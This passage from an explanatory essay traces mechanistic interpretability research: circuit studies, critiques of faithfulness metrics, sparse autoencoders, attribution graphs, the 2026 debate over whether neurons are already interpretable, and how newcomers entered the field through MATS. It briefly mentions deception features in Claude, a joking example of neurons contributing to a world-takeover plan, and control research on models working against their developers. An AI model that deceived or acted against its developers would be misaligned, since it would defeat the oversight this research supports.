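The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When the team added a sentence about Mary, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

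### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained a much simpler model more completely. They trained a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP layer, on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and they trained the model on 30 per cent of them.

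The network soon got every training example right but failed on pairs it hadn't been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotation. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and combines two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

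cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of five waves:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1 and their sum is as large as possible. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ and partly cancel.

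This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. To test it, the team removed individual frequencies from the output. Removing any of the five made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70 per cent. As in activation patching, they changed the part that should matter if the theory was right and checked whether the answer changed as predicted, but they did this within a single run instead of copying activations between runs.

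The explanation also let the team track what happened before the sudden jump, by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The rotation method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. The network then lost its memorized answers, because the training procedure penalized large weights, and the jump followed. The finding interested safety researchers, who worried that dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would happen, and their measures applied only to this task.

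Other studies tested how general the rotation method was. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that earlier researchers got different mechanisms for modular addition just by changing the training settings. This counts against a simple version of Olah's claim that different networks learn the same circuits. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that multiplication seemed to need a messier algorithm because researchers had described it in the wrong mathematical terms. In more suitable terms, the network turns multiplication into addition. A network can therefore look uninterpretable only because nobody has found the right description, and researchers may not know in advance which description to try.

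### Problems with the tests

The 87 per cent score for the Mary-and-John circuit depended on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test in different ways, such as disabling individual connections instead of whole heads, or using activations from one other sentence instead of an average. Scores ranged from below zero, where the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability, to well over 100 per cent, where it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The version that best matched the original hypothesis scored above 100 per cent.

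Even with a fixed method, the score varied widely between sentences, so the good average came partly from scores that were too high offsetting others that were too low. This is a serious problem for safety uses, because an auditor needs to know what a model does in a particular case.

Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers built from known programs, where researchers can check the right answer. In one of them, a connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems essential when it is set to zero, because that destroys the information, but irrelevant when it is replaced with its value from another input, because that changes nothing. Three automatic methods had earlier appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of replacement both to define the circuit and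 to search for it.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what a circuit should explain. If researchers replace activations outside the Mary-and-John circuit with zeros, the circuit has to include the parts that make the model predict a name at all, whereas with averages it only needs the parts that select which name. Miller and colleagues asked researchers to state the exact task and how they tested the circuit. Stating these details removes some of the apparent contradictions, but it does not explain why the same circuit works on one sentence and fails on a similar one.

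Patching can also support a false explanation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change activations only along a chosen direction. Suppose one neuron tracks the name but has no effect on the output, while a second neuron affects the output but always stays at zero in this task. Their activations are (1, 0) on one sentence and (0, 0) on another. Patching from the first sentence into the second along the diagonal between the two neurons changes the second sentence's activations to (0.5, 0.5). This switches on the second neuron, which may change the answer, so the diagonal appears to carry the name even though the model does not use that neuron for this task.

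In this example, copying both neurons completely would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged, so the problem comes from patching along a direction. Makelov and colleagues said their result did not make such patching useless, and explored what further evidence would show that the model really uses a direction.

A third objection is that correctly locating a fact in a model may not help researchers edit it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to find where GPT models store facts, then edited the models to change those facts. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that the place where patching locates a fact does not tell researchers where best to edit it. The location can still be correct, but this finding weakened the hope that knowing it would lead directly to a repair.

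### Circuit-finding in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since automated much of the search. Edge attribution patching, for example, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than testing them one by one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a refined version to GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and chose the smallest circuits with a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace connections between learned features instead of attention heads.

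Researchers can now search for circuits faster, but judging the results is still a problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 using one kind of sentence and tested them on other kinds. One circuit found on two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The experiment doesn't support calling this "the circuit" for identifying indirect objects.

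*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four automatic methods with 30 random seeds for each task. When it compared circuits of the same size found by the same method, the worse one sometimes scored higher on faithfulness. Better search alone would not fix this, because the method had already found a better circuit, and choosing by faithfulness would have rejected it.

Researchers usually respond by testing circuits in more ways. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates each circuit on six kinds of test, including whether it works in isolation and whether a search on fresh data finds it again. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points to shared benchmarks that include models with known circuits. Such benchmarks help show which methods work, though a method that succeeds on a model built from a known program may not succeed on a trained one.

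### Why the results were persuasive

The first circuit studies identified particular attention heads or wrote down an equation, then used these to predict the effects of changing the network. Earlier explanations of language models often described what a component seemed to respond to. For modular addition, the equation described nearly everything the model did, which was unusual for an explanation of a neural network.

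Newcomers could also repeat the work without access to a large company's models. Nanda was an independent researcher when he published the modular addition study, and he put the code online in an annotated notebook. Anthropic published exercises and talks along with its framework. *The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the framework as one of the writer's favourite papers in the field and said it had started a very successful subfield, but also listed the framework's limitations. Critics could use the same small models. Miller challenged the 87 per cent score by running the published circuit in GPT-2 small and measuring it again.

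## Why did sparse autoencoders attract so much effort, and does their premise hold?

The first circuit studies of language models mostly left out the neurons, few of which seemed to have a single clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders offered a possible solution. If a network packs many features into few neurons, a second network might separate them into a readable list, and researchers could then look for circuits among those features.

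The method assumes that neurons mix features because the network has more features than neurons, and that the features an autoencoder learns match the ones the network actually uses. Experiments since 2024 have weakened the case for the second assumption. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had traced some of the original circuits at OpenAI, argued that the first assumption came from misreading the evidence.

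### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to watch superposition happen. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature, and most of them are zero most of the time. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

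W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and Wx is the compressed version of x. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ expands the compressed list back to n numbers. Adding b shifts each number by a constant, and ReLU then turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

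Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present at once, the network stored the two most important, each in its own direction, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five in directions that pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

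The pentagon works because of the ReLU. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose each column has a squared length of 1.45 and every entry of b is −0.45. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the calculation goes as follows:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WᵀWx | 1.45 | 0.45 | −1.17 | −1.17 | 0.45 |
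| After adding b | 1 | 0 | −1.62 | −1.62 | 0 |
| Output x′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first feature leaks into its two neighbours, but b cancels the leak and the ReLU removes the negative values. The error can be much worse when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the output is 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for everything else. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example with concepts, in which a network stores five concepts in two neurons and "dog" and "heart" together might be confused with "apple".

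How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the five features is present in half of inputs, two or more occur together in 81 per cent of inputs. That falls to 8 per cent if each is present in 10 per cent of inputs, and to about one input in a thousand if each is present in 1 per cent. Superposition is therefore worthwhile for a network whose features are rare.

The toy model proves that a network can learn to do this. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves and made them unrelated, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a real model. Mixed neurons are also weak evidence for superposition, because they have other possible causes. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three. In the simplest, a network with two neurons and two features can store the features at right angles to each other but diagonally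 to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of one part of a model, such as the 512 neurons in a layer, and rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a much larger dictionary. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder adds the features back together:

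f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − c) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + c

Here x is the list of activations, f is the list of feature strengths, and bₑ and c are constants. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the sum of features is a poor copy of the original activations. Minimizing this error alone would be useless, because a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons can copy the activations perfectly in endless ways, most of them meaningless. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every feature in use and so pushes the autoencoder to represent each activation with few features. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty, and a higher value leads to fewer features but worse copies. Researchers also fix the length of each column of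 W_d, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be active, which makes the copy too weak. OpenAI's version avoids this by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, and Google DeepMind's version sets a feature to zero unless its strength passes a learned threshold.

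The method assumes that if a few directions can account for each activation, they are the ones the model uses. This is plausible if superposition is right, but researchers have to check it separately because the loss doesn't measure meaning or what the model does with the activations afterwards.

### From 512 neurons to Claude

In late 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using sparse autoencoders to undo superposition, after testing them on artificial data. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied them to small language models in September 2023. A month later Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which made the method popular.

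The Anthropic team chose a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders of different sizes on eight billion samples of the neurons' activations and focused its analysis on a dictionary of about 4,000 features. Many were much easier to describe than the neurons. For example, one responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. A researcher rated features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not guess what it stood for.

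When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's copy, the model lost about a fifth of the benefit it got from those neurons. A larger dictionary could recover some of this lost benefit, but it also changed the features. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three that divided the same text between them. Anthropic called this feature splitting. It was an early sign that the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

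*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method would work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream midway through the model. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads and adds to. They found features for famous people, errors in computer code, flattery and deception. Many of the features responded to the same idea in several languages.

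The best-known feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day in May 2024. The demonstration was persuasive because it was causal and anyone could understand it. The team had found the feature without telling the autoencoder what to look for, inferred its meaning from the text that activated it, and changed the model's behaviour to match.

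The dictionary was far from complete. About 65 per cent of the 34 million features never became active. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The team expected that finding all the features with the same method would take more computing power than it took to train the model.

OpenAI followed in June 2024 with 16 million features for GPT-4. When its researchers passed GPT-4's activations through the autoencoder, the model did only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI also put some of the features online, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) picked some at random. He reported that feature 5140 seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions and passing information to the Admiralty. Arguably, all three involve reporting to an authority. Researchers would later have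 the same argument about whether individual neurons have a single meaning.

That summer Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features for its open Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15 per cent as much computing power as training the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Outsiders could now study features without training autoencoders themselves. By June 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, listed autoencoders from Alibaba, Fudan University and several independent researchers, for models including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4.

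### Tracing a rhyme

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic tried to connect features into circuits with attribution graphs, which it published in March 2025 in two papers about Claude 3.5 Haiku and smaller models.

The researchers first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder copies a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder uses a few features to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input. The researchers could then replace the neurons with the transcoder's features. For one prompt at a time, they also fixed the attention patterns at their values in the original model. This made the effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication, so they could calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They removed the weak connections, grouped similar features,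 and read the result as a diagram. Finally, they changed features in the original model to test whether it behaved as the diagram predicted.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* (2025) describes their best-known example. The researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line, which Claude ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is good evidence of planning, because the intervention changed words that the model had not yet reached.

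Anthropic said the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even then, each graph covered one prompt, left out how the model's attention patterns were computed, and included "error nodes" for whatever the features failed to capture. People needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Without the corrections from these error nodes, the replacement network predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. A success rate of a quarter was impressive for research on a commercial model, but an auditor who has to rule out a dangerous mechanism can't examine only the prompts that produce clear graphs.

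### Are the features real?

Many people judged the dictionaries by whether their features made sense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and had another model describe and score the features. The scores were similar to those for trained models, probably because text has its own structure. A random network still turns each word into a distinctive set of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word without learning anything about the network.

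A high readability score is not enough to establish that a feature belongs to the model, a problem researchers had run into with probes years earlier. This does not make features from trained models worthless, since those in later layers responded to more abstract properties than single words.

A second test repeats the training with a different random starting point. If an autoencoder discovers the model's own features, it should find roughly the same ones each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent were shared between runs. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed more across runs than the newer kind, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful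 way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. A more favourable explanation is that the features are real but each run finds a different part of a much longer list, so no single dictionary contains them all.

The sparsity penalty can also distort the features themselves. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes one way this happens. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by putting the first-letter information into the "short" feature and leaving the S feature off. The S feature then activates on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". For an auditor, this is worse than an obviously bad feature, because a feature for deception could have similar gaps, and no one would notice them by looking at the examples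 that activate it.

Reconstruction error is the most persistent problem. Larger dictionaries reduce it, but some always remains. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions considerably more than adding a random error of the same size. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that large autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as small ones did. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error, so the error has structure that the dictionary failed to learn.

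Sparse autoencoders may struggle partly because of the shape of the features. An autoencoder represents each feature as a straight line, and the feature can only become stronger or weaker along that line. Researchers at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of models, argue that many concepts form curved surfaces instead. In some models, for example, the days of the week form a circle. An autoencoder can only cover a circle with many short pieces, each of which looks like a separate feature.

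Some evidence supports the premise. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the image network where circuits research began. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that were not visible in individual neurons, and split some neurons that respond to several things into more specific features. This is a stronger test than reading a list of features from Claude, because researchers already knew how curve detectors work and what to expect of a new one.

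By 2025 many researchers had lost confidence in sparse autoencoders. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a later post on the same blog as the dog-and-heart example, reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model. It also says that a feature for "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent link to religion, and that simpler methods usually did as well on practical tasks. These results are evidence against using autoencoders to recover a model's true parts, but they don't settle whether the model has such parts or whether researchers needed autoencoders to find them.

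### A V shape instead of a cat and a car

Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis. He claims that a network's own neurons are readable parts, and that the field turned to autoencoders because it had misunderstood a few famous examples.

The main example is InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, which he and his coauthors presented in 2020 as responding to unrelated things. He now thinks it detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that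 it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The V-shape explanation is better than a word that covers cats and cars, because it also lets us predict which other images should activate the neuron and which should not. But it may not account for everything the neuron detects. The 2020 description included cat legs, which fit a V less obviously, and HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars. Someone tracing a circuit needs to know whether the neuron responds to any V or only to certain animals and vehicles that share the shape, because a later neuron might use the signal to recognize a cat.

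Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one meaning and gains others, each related to something it already detects. In his example from a language model, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", then to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think they were unrelated.

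Researchers can test how recursive generalization differs from superposition. Under superposition, a network puts two features in one neuron because they rarely occur together, so their meanings should not matter, whereas under recursive generalization they share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. Another of Cammarata's examples, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, was a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of base64 and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

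The danger in this way of working is that people are good at inventing common themes, and a flexible enough theme will fit almost anything. Dean Ball, who is sympathetic to the essay, illustrates the idea in *The Beauty of Something Grown* with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, among other things, and turns out to detect products made in Italy. Other themes, such as exports, might also explain the list. To tell which theme is right, researchers need to write the description down first and then use it to predict how the neuron will respond to new examples.

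Cammarata's strongest argument against superposition comes from InceptionV1's last layer, where the original team had found almost no neurons they could interpret. He reports that after later improvements in network design, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the network mix features, a network with the same number of neurons should mix them about as much. He blames the old design for overloading the later layers, and the tools for making the result look worse than it was. The argument's weak point is that "easy to interpret" is his own judgement.

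Even if he is right about neurons, there may still be superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but they all add their output to a residual stream of only 1,600 numbers per position. If most of those neurons have distinct meanings, the stream has to carry far more than 1,600 meanings, and the directions that represent them cannot all be at right angles, so the stream would have superposition. Anthropic trained its autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, so the essay is a much better argument against using autoencoders on neurons than against that work.

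### Why 1.7, 70 and 90 per cent are not comparable

The numbers that attracted most attention go back to a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes an attempt to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL automatically, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 looked at passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to guess how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages.
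3. The researchers scored the explanation by how well the guesses matched the neuron's real activations.

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. It also found that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations.

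According to HeadTopics, the figure of 1.7 per cent is the share of neurons that counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. That is about 5,200 neurons. Cammarata's new estimates come from different tests:

| Estimate | Model | What he or his team counted | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 per cent (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's short explanation predicted the activations well enough |
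| About 70 per cent (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron had one main meaning |
| About 90 per cent (2026) | Qwen3-32B | "Poles", or ends, of neurons | The pole had one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The first two rows concern the same model, and the random sample of 500 neurons is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the criterion changed. In 2023 a neuron with one clear meaning still failed if GPT-4 described it badly or could not turn a good description into accurate guesses. That test was probably too harsh, and its result of 1.7 per cent depended partly on GPT-4's abilities, so it was not an estimate of how many neurons had a single meaning. The 2026 test may be too lenient, because a neuron could pass even if its one main meaning left many of its activations unexplained.

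The third row also changes the unit. In GPT-2 a neuron's output is almost always positive or close to zero. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has neurons that multiply two numbers:

output = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the same inputs, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. Since u can be negative, the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. If one pole responded to cooking and the other to tax law, he would count two poles with one meaning each, while someone counting whole neurons would count one neuron with two unrelated meanings. If 90 per cent of poles had a single meaning and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have a single meaning at each pole.

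He also reports that about 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs and that he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. HeadTopics notes that all these figures depend on where he set his thresholds. What he counts as an offshoot matters most. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several AI agents to split a neuron's behaviour into clusters, describes a neuron with separate clusters for causation in context and for the use of prepositions. It treats these as two meanings to explain. Cammarata might well call them one job with an offshoot, and neither description would be wrong.

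Mowshowitz also concluded that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures were not directly comparable, although he thought the work was good and the update important. A fair comparison would use the 2023 simulator and scoring method on the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Having people label the same 500 neurons without knowing which theory their answers would support would also help.

### The replies

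The most enthusiastic responses came largely from people outside interpretability research. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said people might remember the essay as a major moment in the history of science. Mowshowitz quotes Evžen Wybitul, who noticed that people at OpenAI who did not work on interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was fine.

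Neel Nanda, by then the head of interpretability at Google DeepMind, gave the most detailed criticism. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. He thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

His other objection would stand even if every neuron had one main meaning. Hindustan Times describes his worry that researchers might understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and describing each neuron does not explain what a combination does. This is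 Hubinger's distinction between understanding chosen parts and answering a question about the whole model. Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates, since each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. He calls it highly speculative to hope that this might be most of what safety needs.

Other researchers were harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford saw little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent because Cammarata counts neuron poles whose main function he can describe, whereas Hilton was talking about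 how much of the model's workings anyone can explain. Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The companion paper Cammarata had promised came out on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) claim that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. They evaluate their descriptions with four tests, including one similar to OpenAI's 2023 method, in which the description has to predict activations. They also compare neurons with random directions in the same model, a control that autoencoder research had often lacked. If random directions were as easy to describe as neurons, researchers would learn little about the network from a readable description. The paper also sorts a neuron's behaviour into "modes" and allows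 for neurons that have several, such as one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. This is a more cautious position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, so the paper is not an independent replication, but other researchers can now try to replicate its results.

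## Why did so many newcomers choose this field?

Ease of entry is the best-supported explanation of why so many people chose mechanistic interpretability over other kinds of AI safety research. Most other explanations rely on what a few researchers have said about themselves. In 2020, a newcomer who liked *Zoom In* could join a chat channel and ask the researchers what to work on. By 2023, a newcomer could follow a written guide, load a language model with software made for studying it, pick a question from a public list and apply for a paid place with a mentor.

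### The way in

Neel Nanda did much to make the field easier to enter. When the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him, he was doing independent research and producing resources to help the field grow. His *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of forum posts from around the start of 2023, gave beginners questions sorted by difficulty. His software library TransformerLens lets a researcher load an open model such as GPT-2 and save or change its activations in a few lines of code, which makes activation patching simple enough for a beginner.

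Nanda also tried to persuade people that they needed to know less than they thought. In a guide to the prerequisites, he and Smith wrote that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". He later told Wiblin that he sometimes met people who thought they needed a maths degree to work on AI safety. He had one, but had used little of it beyond linear algebra and the basics of probability, information theory and multivariable calculus.

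Other organisations added courses and events. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, ran a programme called REMIX in the winter of 2022–23, in which newcomers tried to explain the behaviour of small language models. ARENA, a London course in the engineering side of safety research, put its exercises online, including one on building a small transformer from scratch. Apart Research, another non-profit, held weekend hackathons.

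Until mid-2023, the community shared most of its work on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Many computational linguists did not know about this work, but an outsider with no university post could read the newest results and talk to the people who produced them.

Nanda's *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) describes a very short route into the field. The reader first spends at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics: coding a small transformer and learning to use activation patching, probes and ready-made sparse autoencoders. The reader then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, the reader starts to aim for publishable work in sprints of a week or two, and Nanda advises dropping a project after each sprint unless it looks really promising.

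One exercise is to make GPT-2 small sound happier. The student gets another language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 and records the residual stream at a middle layer. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

v = mean(activations on happy prompts) − mean(activations on sad prompts)

While GPT-2 writes its answers, the student adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream x:

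x′ = x + αv

A language model then rates how happy the answers sound. The student has to try several values of α because the effect depends heavily on it. This small experiment has a hypothesis, a causal test and a measurement, and the student doesn't have to train anything.

### Who got a place

The best-documented programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 429 people applied that winter and 63 got a place. Scholars received a $30-an-hour stipend, and most worked in Berkeley for at least part of the ten weeks.

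Replying to readers of the retrospective, Ryan Kidd of MATS gave the share of scholars in each area:

| Area | Aim | Share of scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain what happens inside models | 44 per cent |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | Test or show what models can do | 18 per cent |
| Oversight and control | Supervise very capable models, and limit the harm if one works against its developers | 17 per cent |
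| Agent foundations | Develop a mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 8 per cent |
| Formal verification | Prove that a system has certain properties | 3 per cent |

The first row covers more than mechanistic interpretability. The programme counted interpretability of some kind in 52 per cent of the final presentations and mechanistic interpretability in 37 per cent.

Nanda's scholars went through an extra stage. He asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show their progress. He then admitted 30 people to a remote training course, where they read papers such as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and *Toy Models of Superposition* and watched him do research. One group discussed whether the field was useful at all. The course ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Ten people, about a sixth of that winter's scholars, then went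 on to the main programme under his supervision.

Applications then grew much faster than places. MATS received 1,221 applications for its next programme, in summer 2024, according to its slides. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned online analysis, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. If those numbers are right, about one applicant in 18 received an offer, compared with one in seven in winter 2023–24. The figures cover every research area, so they show growing interest in AI safety research as a whole but not how much of it was in interpretability.

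Mechanistic interpretability probably grew faster than technical AI safety research as a whole, though the best available comparison is rough. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the number of people working full time on technical AI safety doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability had grown to a couple of hundred people, and Wiblin put the number five years earlier at a handful. The two estimates may not count the same people.

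### What happened to them afterwards

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports a survey of alumni from the first four programmes, which ran up to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Since joining MATS, 68 per cent had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had done well may have been more likely to reply. The survey does not separate interpretability from other areas.

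A later recruitment notice, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, reports that the programme has had 446 fellows over four years. It says about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Some went on to build tools for later newcomers. According to MATS, a scholar from summer 2024 co-founded Decode Research, which makes interpretability tools.

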